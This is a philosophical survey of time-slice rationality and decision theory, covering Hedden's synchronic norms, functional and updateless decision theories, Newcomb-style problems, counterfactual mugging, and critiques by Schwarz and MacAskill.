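Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss deny that an earlier self has any special authority over a later one. According to Moss's *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* (2015), what is rational for a person at a time depends on her mental states at that time. Hedden divides his version into two claims, Synchronicity and Impartiality. Under Synchronicity, the attitudes a person ought to have now don't depend directly on her attitudes at other times, though her past can still matter through traces in her present state of mind, such as memories. Under Impartiality, her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times should play the same role as her beliefs about other people's attitudes. If Ana remembers that last night she expected rain, this should count for as much as learning that an equally well-informed neighbour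 did.

Hedden gives two reasons for the view. The first comes from cases in which philosophers disagree about personal identity. Suppose a machine in New York scans a woman and vaporizes her, and exact copies of her appear in Los Angeles and San Francisco. We can work out what each copy ought to believe from that copy's evidence alone, without settling whether the woman survives as either one. The second reason is a mild internalism, on which being rational means believing and acting sensibly from one's own perspective. Hedden takes a person's perspective to consist of her present mental state.

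### Options as decisions

The view affects what counts as a person's options. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that a person's options can't simply be the acts she is able to perform. Suppose a hiker could wade across a fast-flowing creek, and that would be best, but she seriously doubts that she could. It would be strange to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. So an option must be something she both can do and believes she can do. Hedden adds that people with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. Otherwise the right advice could differ for two hikers with identical states of mind, and neither could tell which advice was meant for her.

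Hedden thinks only decisions meet all these conditions. In his view, a person's options at a time are the decisions she can make at that time, and the rational "ought" applies only to these decisions. He doesn't commit to an account of which decisions people can make, but he considers Bratman's. On Bratman's account, a person can decide to do something unless she believes the decision would be ineffective. This would explain why Ana can't decide at midnight to drink the toxin if she expects to change her mind.

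Hedden applies his theory to a professor who has to accept or decline an invitation to write for a prestigious volume. Suppose accepting and writing the article is worth 10 to the professor, declining is worth 0, and accepting but never writing is worth −5. If he is 90% sure that he would never write it, accepting is worth −3.5, so he ought to decline. Yet it seems he also ought to accept and write, since he is able to and that would be best. Hedden answers that the professor's only options are the decisions he can make now. Accepting and writing isn't one of them, because the writing depends on later decisions, and any decision now that involves accepting will probably end badly. Under cohesive decision theory, the professor ought to accept, just as Meacham's alcoholic ought to go to the bar. Hedden allows that a weak-willed professor may be irrational for lacking control over his later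 selves, but not for declining.

### Bad sequences without bad choices

Hedden denies that a sequence of acts can be an option, because it takes several decisions at different times. This affects the common argument that someone is irrational because her choices foreseeably add up to a result she dislikes.

One of his examples is Parfit's Russian nobleman, who is 20 and a fervent leftist but knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 when he is 60. Today he can sign a binding contract to give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes. At 60, he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes, whether or not he has signed. The two gifts would cancel out.

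| | He gives nothing to the right at 60 | He gives to the right at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| He signs at 20 | Best at 20, worst at 60 | Third best at both ages |
| He doesn't sign | Second best at both ages | Worst at 20, best at 60 |

At 20, he prefers to sign no matter what he expects to do later, and at 60 he prefers to give to the right no matter what he did earlier. He therefore gives everything away to no effect, although at both ages he would rather have made neither gift. Hedden calls such a sequence tragic, meaning that at every time the person prefers some other possible sequence.

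Hedden reconstructs the case against the nobleman's preferences as follows. The nobleman ought to sign, he ought to give to the right at 60, and he ought not to do both. He can't satisfy all three requirements, so his preferences guarantee that he will do something he ought not to do. A rational person couldn't be in that position. But the argument works only if "ought" applies to the pair of gifts as well as to each gift, and it doesn't apply to the pair if options are decisions.

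The nobleman can still make one decision about both gifts, so whether he chose badly depends on what he believed about his control over his later self. If he rightly believed that he would carry out whatever he decided, it was irrational to sign and leave the other gift for later, because he could have decided to sign at 20 and give nothing at 60. If he made that decision but was wrong about his self-control, he may reconsider at 60 and give to the right. Neither decision was irrational given what he believed and wanted at the time. The same is true if he signed believing that nothing he decided at 20 would affect what he did at 60.

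Hedden compares the young and old nobleman to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. People don't usually conclude from the bad result that either prisoner, or the pair, was irrational. Hedden thinks we should say the same about two time slices of one person.

*Time-Slice Rationality* extends this diagnosis to a person whose goals stay the same while her probabilities change. Suppose Dora is 50% confident of E and 75% confident of H given E. But if she learns E, she will be only 65% confident of H, which violates conditionalization. A bookmaker pays her a cent to accept two bets today, and will pay her another cent to accept a third if she learns E.

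| | E and H | E but not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet, today | +$25 | −$75 | $0 |
| Second bet, today | +$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Third bet, after learning E | −$35 | +$65 | No bet |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

Each bet is exactly fair by the probabilities Dora has when she accepts it, so the extra cent makes it worth taking. But she is certain to lose $5, less a cent or two. By today's probabilities, the third bet loses $10 on average if E is true, so Dora has a good reason to stop her later self from taking it if she can.

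Defenders of conditionalization conclude that Dora is irrational. Hedden replies that they are assuming what they need to prove, since two people with different opinions could lose money together in this way without either being irrational. Someone might object that Dora cares about her later self, whereas the prisoners don't care about each other. Hedden answers that any such concern should be part of her present preferences. That concern wouldn't help in this case, because Dora's earlier and later selves want the same money and disagree only about how to get it.

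Hedden thinks some preferences that lead to losses like these are irrational. Someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple will pay ten cents for each of three trades and end up with the pies she started with. He thinks her preferences are irrational, even if nobody ever offers her a trade, because reasons couldn't support all of them at once. He finds nothing wrong with Eve's preferences in Satan's Apple, although they lead to a far greater loss.

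### From a policy to an act

A policy isn't an option for a time slice either. When Omega asks Clara for $100, she can decide to pay or to refuse. She can also decide to pay in every such case from now on, but that decision comes after the toss. The policy of paying was worth $4,950 before the toss. Anyone who cites this figure as a reason for Clara to pay has to explain why the merit of the policy counts in favor of the act.

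Hedden's theory of options doesn't rule out such an explanation, because it specifies what Clara should rank but not how to rank it. Hedden ranks decisions by expected utility, using the agent's current probabilities, and by that standard Clara should refuse. Meacham's revised formula also selects a single act based on present attitudes, but it ranks whole strategies first. One can therefore accept that Clara's only options are decisions and still use policies to evaluate them, if one can justify doing so.

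Schwarz (2024), in *Aggregating utility across time*, agrees that people should treat their future selves as they would treat other agents. A person's later choices are then states of the world, like the weather, so "all decision problems are really one-shot decision problems". In the desert, Ben has to predict whether he will pay in town, just as he has to predict what the driver will do. Once he arrives, he faces a new problem with $1,000 at stake.

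But in Schwarz's account, the outcomes of a one-shot problem include everything about the course of events that matters to the agent now. A chess player, for example, may care how she wins as well as whether she wins. If Ben, once in town, cares about having kept his word, then keeping it is part of the outcome, and he needs no norm binding him to his earlier plan.

### Norms for processes

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, grants that a person's mental states at a time settle what attitudes she ought to have at that time, but denies that this rules out diachronic norms. Something can happen over an interval without happening at any instant, which Zeno overlooked when he argued that an arrow never moves because there is no instant at which it moves. Likewise, a person can disobey the order "Don't move!" over an interval but not at a single instant. Podgorski proposes that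 diachronic norms apply to processes such as reasoning. Whether a process is rational would depend on the person's mental states throughout it, which fits Hedden's internalism. It would also depend on how those states cause one another, so we wouldn't have to settle who is identical to whom.

In one of Podgorski's examples, Minnie enjoys breaking promises but superstitiously keeps any she makes on the thirteenth of the month. On the thirteenth, she promises a friend that she will come to his party. He begins to form a belief about whether she will come, but forgets the date at the moment the belief is complete. The evidence he has at that moment suggests that she will stay away. Podgorski thinks he is still rational to form the belief that she will come, because he had no chance to respond to the loss of evidence.

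In another example, lightning strikes a woman halfway through some reasoning and she forgets what she was thinking. Elsewhere, lightning puts a second woman's brain into the state of someone halfway through the same reasoning, and she completes it. Together they go through the same series of mental states as someone who reasons normally. But neither forms a belief in response to evidence, so Podgorski concludes that the rationality of forming a belief can't be reduced to what is rational at each instant.

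These examples suggest that reasoning has standards of its own, but they don't show that plans have authority. A norm for processes might forbid Ana to drop her intention through muddled thinking, but it wouldn't follow that she has to drink if she reconsiders carefully in the afternoon and finds she would gain nothing by drinking. Such a norm is even less help with the Clara whom Omega created after the toss, because none of her mental processes began before it.

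### The cost of allowing people to discard evidence

Carr (2015), in *Don't Stop Believing*, argues that giving up diachronic norms has unacceptable results. Suppose a man with strong views about whether capital punishment deters crime learns of a study that counts against them, then involuntarily loses all memory of it and is as confident as before. His beliefs may fit the evidence he has at each moment, so if all norms are synchronic, he has done nothing wrong. But Carr considers discarding evidence a standard example of irrationality. Carr also imagines a woman whose beliefs are perfectly coherent at any given moment but change completely every minute, so that she says she is from Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph.

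Hedden uses Uniqueness, the principle that a body of evidence supports only one state of belief, to explain why people's beliefs should normally be stable. If this principle is true, there is a single rational prior P, and a person whose total evidence is E should give each hypothesis H the probability P(H | E). Her beliefs will then be stable as long as her evidence is. Hedden thinks that if a demon kept changing her experiences and erasing her memories, her beliefs should change every time, which would be unfortunate but not irrational.

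Carr and Podgorski both doubt that this answer works without a suitable account of evidence. If a person's evidence is what she believes or knows, it changes whenever her beliefs do, so it can't keep them stable. If it is only her present experience, it is too little to support most of what she believes. The dispute continues in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians* (Cassell 2025), which examines attempts to replace diachronic norms with synchronic rules that mimic them over time.

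Hedden also objects that conditionalization would require someone who is certain today that he had cereal for breakfast to remain certain long after he has forgotten it. Carr answers that forgetting falls short of an ideal, as does failing to believe everything that follows from one's beliefs. Nobody can meet either ideal, but Carr thinks a person can be irrational even when she is doing her best.

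Even if Carr is right, a norm against discarding evidence isn't the norm an updateless theory would need. Clara remembers that the coin landed tails. The norm requires her to keep believing this, and gives her no reason to set it aside when she makes her choice.

### Why changing one's mind looks irrational

Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, tries to explain why people seem to be subject to norms across time even if they aren't. Suppose a game show offers a contestant two boxes, one containing a ski holiday and the other a beach holiday. She puts a $50 voucher in one of the boxes and then chooses which box to take. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher in that box, but a moment later she comes to prefer skiing and takes the other one. Putting the voucher with the beach holiday was reasonable as long as she thought her preference was no more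 than 50% likely to change. Still, the whole sequence looks foolish, because she could have had both the ski holiday and the voucher.

On another show, the contestant prefers a ranch holiday to a cruise but doesn't know which box holds which. Everyone knows that the host decided by rolling a die and that the ranch holiday had a five in six chance of going in box B. She puts the voucher in box B, learns that the ranch holiday is in box A, and takes box A. She too could have had the same holiday with an extra $50, but she seems unlucky rather than irrational.

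Doody suggests that people want to be able to tell flattering but plausible stories about themselves because they depend on cooperation, and someone who keeps changing her mind or losing bets looks like an unreliable partner. The first contestant could have hidden her change of mind by taking the beach holiday, while the second could not hide that she had lost a bet. People may have acquired this desire because it helped them cooperate, but they now have it for its own sake, even when nobody is watching. If the first contestant was irrational, it was because she acted against a desire she had at the time she chose the box.

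Other considerations can outweigh this desire. In a case from Sartre, a student joins the army to fight the Nazis, but after basic training he goes home to care for his sick mother. He would have done better to stay with her from the start, yet people judge him less harshly than the first contestant. Doody attributes this to the high stakes, the months between his choices, and the possibility that such choices change what kind of person he is. Doody quotes Moss, who had observed that people are most inclined to condemn changes of mind that are quick, unreflective, repeated or strategic. Moss thinks the time-slice view explains this more easily than a general norm against changing one's mind. Doody is not convinced, because a defender of the norm could say that the student violated it but deserves more sympathy.

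Doody's proposal could give Ben a reason to pay the driver if he promised to and wants to think of himself as reliable. It doesn't give Clara the same kind of reason if she has never considered the case, since she has no earlier choice to be consistent with.

### What a single time slice has to work with

If Hedden and Moss are right, Ana has no reason to drink in the afternoon just because she formed an intention at midnight, and resolute choice can't be a requirement of rationality. One might try to save it by replacing the rule of following the plans you made yesterday with the rule of following the plans you now believe you made yesterday, a contrast Doody draws. The new rule satisfies Synchronicity because it depends only on present beliefs, but it conflicts with Impartiality if it gives those plans special weight because they are your own. Meacham's revised formula has the same problem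 if Ann's "initial credences" are credences she once had. If they are an objective ur-prior, the formula doesn't favour anyone's past attitudes.

Hedden's theory of belief already includes such a prior, P, but leaves open whether Clara should rank policies by P alone or by P together with her evidence. There may be more than one acceptable prior, because simplicity and explanatory power sometimes favour different hypotheses. Hedden thinks a person should then use the whole set of acceptable priors. If some of them give heads a probability of 0.5, which favours a policy of paying Omega, and others give it 0.005, which favours refusing, Clara needs a further rule to decide between the policies.

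The two claims also don't limit what a person may care about now. Clara might care about what happens in the branch where the coin landed heads, even though she knows it landed tails. This preference would belong to her present time slice, so she could act on it without deferring to an earlier one.

Finally, Hedden leaves aside the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory, so his account of options doesn't settle what depends on a decision. An evidential theorist can take one box in Newcomb's problem through a single decision based only on her current probabilities, but Clara can't justify paying in this way once she knows that the coin landed tails. If she is to pay for the sake of the $10,000, her decision must be connected in some other way to what Omega would have done if the coin had landed heads.

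## Subjunctive dependence as a reason available in the moment, 2017 to 2023

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a connection of this kind in *Functional Decision Theory*. They say that two physical systems computing the same function both "subjunctively depend" on it. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but both show 7336, and if the sum were different, both would show a different number. A coincidental match, such as both calculators being pink, doesn't count, because one would still be pink if the other were green.

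A person can take the place of one of the calculators. In *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, someone predicts that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42, and their prediction depends on the addition function just as the calculator's output does. Similarly, a predictor who works out what an agent will do has to work through the agent's decision procedure. Under functional decision theory, the agent treats her choice as the output of a function that the predictor has also computed, and picks the output that leads to the best results overall. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls the theory a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

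### What the formula does with an observation

Yudkowsky and Soares give the rule as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

P stands for the agent's probabilities and x for what she has observed. G is a diagram of what depends on what, with arrows running from her decision function both to her act and to any accurate prediction of it. V is the utility of the outcome, and E denotes its expected value. On the right-hand side, FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in her model of the world that stands for the output of the function she is now computing. She can reason about this output before she knows what it is, just as one can write "the sum of 6288 and 1048" before adding the numbers. For each possible act a, "do" sets the output to a and recalculates whatever depends on it, leaving everything else unchanged. "Argmax" selects the act with the highest expected utility.

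The formula for causal decision theory has "do(Act = a), Obs = x" in the same place. Functional theory thus makes two changes. The agent supposes a different output of her decision function, not just a different physical act, and the condition "Obs = x" is gone. The observation is now only an input to the function. An agent who sees x sets the output for the input x, and if she had seen y, she would have set the output for y. In neither case does she discard the possibilities that conflict with what she sees. Dai's algorithm treats its input in the same way, so functional theory is updateless as written. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that ranks whole policies, like Dai's corrected theory, but say that the difference doesn't matter in their examples.)

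They aren't entirely consistent about this. They allow that an agent may already have updated her model of the world on her observations, in which case P already reflects some of her evidence. The formula doesn't determine which facts belong in P and which in x. Dai's formula likewise didn't require Clara to set aside how the coin landed while remembering that she was dealing with Omega. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, they also put the condition "Obs = full" back into the formula but ignore it in the calculation. Using it would have reversed their verdict.

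### Newcomb's problem and the software twin

Suppose Fay follows functional decision theory and faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. If her function outputs "one box", the predictor has probably filled the opaque box, and Fay can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If it outputs "both", the predictor has probably left the box empty, and Fay can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. The first expected payoff is higher, so she takes one box.

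Fay can do this calculation with her current probabilities. She hasn't seen what is in the opaque box, so she has no observation to set aside. She also doesn't have to defer to her earlier self. Yesterday's prediction matters because the predictor computed Fay's decision function, and it would matter just as much if the predictor had computed it by studying a stranger who decides in the same way. This fits Hedden's requirement that a person give no special weight to her own past attitudes. If Fay is right to count everything that depends on her decision function, her present time slice has sufficient reason to take one box.

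In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith argues that a decision should take into account more than what it causes, using a case without a predictor. You are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, moves it far away and gives you both exactly the same inputs. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. Your choice has no causal effect on your copy's, so under causal decision theory you should take the $1,000. If you are 99% sure that your copy will take the $1,000, then under that theory taking it is worth $11,000 and sending the million is worth $10,000. But if you send the million, your copy is certain to do the same, so you will receive $1,000,000. Carlsmith adds that you can even choose what appears on your copy's whiteboard, light-years away, by writing it on yours.

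Carlsmith thinks this argument works equally well before and after the copying. He isn't recommending that you commit in advance to something that will look silly later. He also thinks that your choice and your copy's would probably stay closely correlated despite small differences, such as your hat being blue and your copy's red, and that you should take this into account.

Evidential theory recommends the same choices in both cases, since Fay's choice is evidence about the prediction and yours is evidence about your copy. Evidential and functional theory differ on another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, infallible predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. An evidential theorist who gets the letter pays, because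 paying would prove that the house has no termites. A functional theorist refuses, because whether the house has termites doesn't depend on her decision function. If p is the probability of termites, being disposed to refuse costs her p × $1,000,000 on average, and being disposed to pay costs her that plus (1 − p) × $1,000.

### Two full boxes

Fay faces a version of Newcomb's problem by Gary Drescher in which both boxes are transparent. The small box contains $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the large box only if she predicted that Fay would leave the small box behind on seeing both boxes full. Fay sees that both are full.

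Her formula still tells her to take one box. Suppose that she would take both if she saw that the large box was empty. If her output for the input "full" is "one box", the predictor fills the large box 99% of the time, and Fay can expect

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

If her output is "both", the predictor usually leaves the large box empty, and Fay can expect

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

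Both calculations include possibilities in which the large box is empty, although Fay is looking at a million dollars. If she kept only the possibilities that fit "Obs = full", she would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes.

The prediction still depends on Fay's decision function, as it did when the box was opaque. But now that she can see the money, this dependence favours taking one box only if possibilities she knows to be false still count. Likewise, in counterfactual mugging, Omega's prediction depends on Clara's decision function, but she would have received the $10,000 only in a branch that she knows didn't happen. Under the formula, she should pay because P still gives heads a probability of one half. Functional decision theory therefore combines dependence on a function with evaluation from a prior standpoint, and someone could accept the dependence without accepting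 that standpoint.

| | Causal | Evidential | Functional, but updateful | Updateless, including functional theory as written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Transparent Newcomb, with both boxes full | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in town | Keep the money | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay |
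| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

The updateful functional agent in the table supposes an output and then keeps only the possibilities that fit what she has observed. She agrees with the evidential theorist in all four cases. She would also pay on receiving the termite letter, because if she supposes that she pays, the letter's arrival means the house is sound, and if she supposes that she refuses, it means the house has termites.

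Yudkowsky and Soares note that transparent Newcomb has the same structure as the hitchhiker's problem, with the million in place of the rescue and the $1,000 in place of the driver's fee. They suggest that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes do so because dying in a desert is a vivid image and cheating a rescuer seems wrong. They argue that an agent with advance notice would commit to taking one box, and that if committing is rational, so is acting as though one had committed. They add that an evidential theorist would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the boxes, whereas a functional theorist never expects information to make her worse off. But they rely most on the fact that people who take one box almost always find a million dollars in it.

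The argument from commitment appeals to an earlier self, though only an imagined one. The argument from wealth doesn't, but it compares what people can expect before they look in the boxes, and Fay has already looked.

### Time-slice functional theory

A reader commenting on a post by DiGiovanni proposed a "timeslice" functional theory and asked whether it already had a name. Its verdicts match those of updateful functional theory in the table. The agent takes one box in ordinary Newcomb because of subjunctive dependence. If the boxes are transparent, she takes both, because her certainty about the contents "supersedes" the dependence. She refuses to pay Omega because a time slice that sees tails doesn't care about the other branch. Since this refusal depends on what the agent wants, a time slice with different preferences might pay.

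An updateful agent could also reason in a different order. Fay could first take account of everything she sees and then ask what would have been different if her decision function had given another output. She sees a full box and concludes that the predictor probably understood her correctly. If her function had output "both", the predictor would have foreseen it and left the box empty. Fay therefore takes one box without having ignored any evidence. (If she had expected to take both, she would have seen the full box as evidence that the predictor had made a mistake.) Ben can likewise reason that he would still be in the desert if his function's output had been to keep the money. The woman with the letter can refuse to pay, because her function's output makes no difference to whether there are termites.

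This doesn't help Clara. The coin landed tails, and that doesn't depend on her decision function, so paying would leave her $100 poorer. She has a reason to pay only from a standpoint that still treats heads as possible.

Soares reasons similarly about the hitchhiker. He told Carlsmith that if the driver is accurate, being in town and not paying isn't a real possibility, so a person who imagines keeping the money should imagine dying in the desert. Soares thinks the common complaint that theories like his pass up a guaranteed gain misses the point, because the dispute is about which outcomes are possible. Carlsmith replied that an objector might then call the theory plainly wrong about what would happen if the hitchhiker didn't pay. Soares agreed that this would be a valid objection, but he believes the causal theorists are the ones who are wrong.

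### Whether the algorithm is what decides

Carlsmith describes control over a distant copy as a kind of magic. Soares replies that it seems magical only if "you" refers to a single physical copy. He argues that if the same algorithm runs in several places, or at several times, no further fact makes one of those instances the real you. He also distinguishes a whole person from the much smaller algorithm that the person uses for simple decisions. A predictor who has no idea what you would draw on a whiteboard may still know whether you would take one box, because she only has to compute the smaller algorithm. Soares denies that he personally controls the past. In his view, the algorithm controls what happens after each time something runs it, and the predictor ran it before he chose.

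Calling Fay an algorithm describes what her present time slice is doing when it decides, so it doesn't remove the time slice. It might seem to end the dispute about norms across time, because the predictor's model yesterday and Fay today would be carrying out one decision in two places, with neither binding the other. But P, G and x are Fay's own probabilities, picture of what depends on what, and observation. If her beliefs changed overnight, she would be running the function on different inputs, and yesterday's prediction would depend on the new output only if the predictor had foreseen the change. After the exchange, Carlsmith still identified with his whole self and expected further argument to become a debate about "the best way to talk".

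Someone might use the identification to defend paying Omega. If the coin lands heads, Omega computes the same function on the input "tails" that Clara computes when it lands tails, so the input can't be evidence of how the coin landed. The 2010 post that explained Dai's theory in terms of one player acting in two places made a similar argument. But Clara knows more than the input reveals. She knows that the coin landed tails and that a real Omega is asking her for real money. This knowledge is part of her present state of mind, and the argument requires her to decide as though she lacked it.

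### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's article for a philosophy journal and later published his objections. In one of his examples, a man will be ruined by an indiscretion unless he pays a blackmailer $1 once. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse, because blackmailers who predict well rarely target people who refuse. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls this advice insane. The man is already being blackmailed, so he can't choose to avoid blackmail. Schwarz admits he can't prove this from premises both sides accept.

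Yudkowsky and Soares defend refusal in a case with larger sums. The victim can pay $1,000 or lose $1,000,000, and the blackmailer sends a letter only if she predicts that he will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. People disposed to refuse then lose $900 on average, while people disposed to pay lose $1,000. The theory therefore recommends refusing, even to someone who is holding the letter and knows the blackmailer misjudged him. If the error rate were above 0.1%, it would recommend paying. This defence averages over people who never receive a letter, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects the prior standpoint.

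Schwarz adds that people who follow functional decision theory do better only by some measures. Among people who face a blackmailer's demand, those who pay come out ahead. An engineer who wanted an agent that rarely gets blackmailed might give it a disposition to refuse, or might build a causal decision theorist with strong pride, who would rather ruin the blackmailer than pay. The proud agent would have an ordinary reason to refuse when the demand came.

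In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He is sure that having one would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so it recommends that he have one. Yudkowsky and Soares claim the theory is superior only on "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's own behaviour in the problem at hand. They could exclude this case because the son's existence depended on his father's choice. That might excuse the theory's poor results, but the theory would still advise the son to make himself miserable for the sake of an existence he already has.

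Schwarz also doubts that the central supposition makes sense. If a function outputs "one box" for a certain input, it does so by mathematical necessity, so supposing otherwise means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians do this to derive contradictions, but anything follows from a contradiction. It would then be true both that the large box would have been empty if the function had output "both" and that it would have been full. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They consider the problem technical, because people reason sensibly about unsettled mathematical claims and the agent only needs to know how a prediction would change.

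Schwarz wonders why the agent shouldn't just suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem, which is at least possible. This might suit a defender of time slices, since it concerns the agent's present disposition. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a related idea, that the agent should suppose she has a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor has computed her actual function, so one would still have to say how the prediction would change if that function behaved differently.

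### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives a case where the updateless verdict has a much worse outcome. You must take one of two open boxes. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right-hand box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in the left-hand box only if she predicted that you would take the right-hand one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take the right-hand box, so she placed the bomb. You are alone in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

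Under functional decision theory, you should take the left-hand box. If your function outputs "left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw it and put no bomb there. The expected loss from going left is therefore 1/10²⁴ of whatever you would lose by burning to death, while going right always costs $100. Left is the better policy unless you value avoiding that death at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that you can see the bomb. He thinks any plausible theory must respect his principle that someone who is certain what each act would lead to should choose the act with the best result.

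Defenders compare this criticism to faulting a good gambling strategy because it sometimes loses, since almost everyone disposed to go left finds no bomb and saves $100. Critics answer that the comparison would be fair if you chose before looking, but the case begins after you have seen the bomb. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* recasts the problem with a hacker who locks a company's files only if he expects the company to pay $100. A company that never pays will almost never be attacked, and the post accepts the rare disaster as a consequence of a good policy. It sums up the dispute as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and denies that the word "rational" settles which side is correct. A reader commented that the two sides are compatible because they answer different questions. But the person looking at the bomb has one choice to make, and the merits of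 the policy give her a reason to go left only if they count in favour of the act.

MacAskill has a further objection, which also threatens the ordinary Newcomb verdict. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators compute the same function if the sign means the opposite there, and different functions if it means the same. He thinks no deeper fact settles which function the foreign calculator computes, and so no fact settles whether a predictor has run your algorithm. He also notes that a predictor may not need your algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, she can do better than chance by asking where you come from. Functional theory then seems to recommend taking both boxes, although many people want to take one for reasons unrelated to how the predictor works.

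*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts taking both boxes in the nationality case, because the agent's decision doesn't change her nationality. For the calculators, it proposes counting two processes as equivalent if the inputs and outputs of one can be translated into those of the other. The agent uses an equivalence only where she can find it and gain from it, and otherwise follows causal decision theory. What she should do therefore depends partly on which equivalences she can recognize. A defender of time slices can accept this, because the agent has that ability at the moment she chooses. But the pragmatic agent also ranks whole rules for responding to inputs, so her theory still needs a reason for judging her act by the merits of a rule.

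### Hedden's counterfactuals

Hedden, a leading defender of time-slice rationality, has argued for a theory that may give time slices a simpler way to treat subjunctive dependence as a reason. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), he argues that people should evaluate an act by what would probably happen if they performed it, whether or not the act would cause it. For example, if the world is deterministic, then had someone acted differently, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different, even though nobody can cause such a difference.

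Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives Hedden's preferred formula as

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) · V(O)

Here A □→ O means that outcome O would come about if the agent performed act A, P is her probability for this, and V is the value of O. In one of Hedden's cases, the agent chooses between two bets on the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that she takes bet A. Bet A costs $10 and bet B costs $1, and each pays $11 if the proposition is true. If the proposition's truth value is treated as fixed, B looks $9 better whether the proposition is true or false. But in a deterministic world, everyone who takes A gains $1 and everyone who takes B loses $1. A is better by Hedden's formula, because the proposition would be true if she took A and false if she took B. Gallow replies that causal theorists have nearly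 always used counterfactuals themselves, and that some of them would also choose A.

In Newcomb's problem, which choice the formula ranks higher depends on how one reads the counterfactual. Suppose someone has taken both boxes and found the opaque one empty. On the first reading, if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would have a million dollars. On the second, the predictor would still have expected her to take both, so she would have nothing. Gallow takes the standard counterfactuals that Hedden discusses to be of the second kind, which favours taking both boxes. Schwarz grants that the first reading can become available if the predictor is highly reliable, a point he credits to Terry Horgan, but he finds the second more natural.

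A defender of time slices who adopted the former reading could keep Hedden's account of options and still take one box. She would reason as Fay did when Fay took in the evidence first, but without supposing that a function gave an output it couldn't give. Ben could likewise pay the driver because he would otherwise still be in the desert. Such a theory may be hard to keep separate from evidential decision theory. Fusco argues in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that an agent's probabilities for counterfactuals about her own acts collapse into evidential probabilities once one takes into account that she will conditionalize on the act. But on either reading, the coin would have landed tails even if Clara had paid Omega.

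## A rational requirement or a preference about branches that did not happen

Since Clara can't change how the coin landed, she has a reason to pay only if the heads branch still matters after she knows it didn't happen. Rationality may require everyone to care about that branch, so that any rational person in her position would pay. Or Clara may just happen to care about it, and someone who doesn't can refuse without making a mistake.

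According to *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a defender of the requirement has to give people a reason for the updateless act that doesn't already assume the updateless standpoint. People need such a reason because they aren't born updateless, and when the updateless act differs from the updateful one, it looks bad to them by their current standards.

### An offer to change oneself

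The main argument for the requirement appeals to reflective consistency. A theory is reflectively consistent if an agent who follows it would not change how she chooses, even if she could. Suppose Clara is updateful and learns today that Omega will examine her tonight and toss the coin tomorrow. Someone offers her a pill that will make her pay if the coin lands tails. She takes it because it is as good as a commitment.

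A comment under the AI researcher Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) argues that ordinary expected utility is enough to justify accepting such offers, so reflective consistency forces agents to become fully updateless. The commenter adds that studying any other kind of theory is a waste of time because an AI wouldn't keep it for long. Researchers are still working on the underlying question. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time and sketches results for several versions of updateless theory.

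It is hard to deny that Clara should take the pill, since it will lead Omega to predict that she pays. Now suppose nobody offered her a pill, and the coin has landed tails. Paying can no longer give her any chance of the $10,000, so her earlier reason for wanting to change her later self is not a reason for her later self to pay. DiGiovanni grants that it might be reasonable to convince oneself of updatelessness in advance, but denies that the later self does best by acting on it. The pill would guarantee that Clara pays, but this doesn't show that paying is rational, because a pill could also make her do something irrational.

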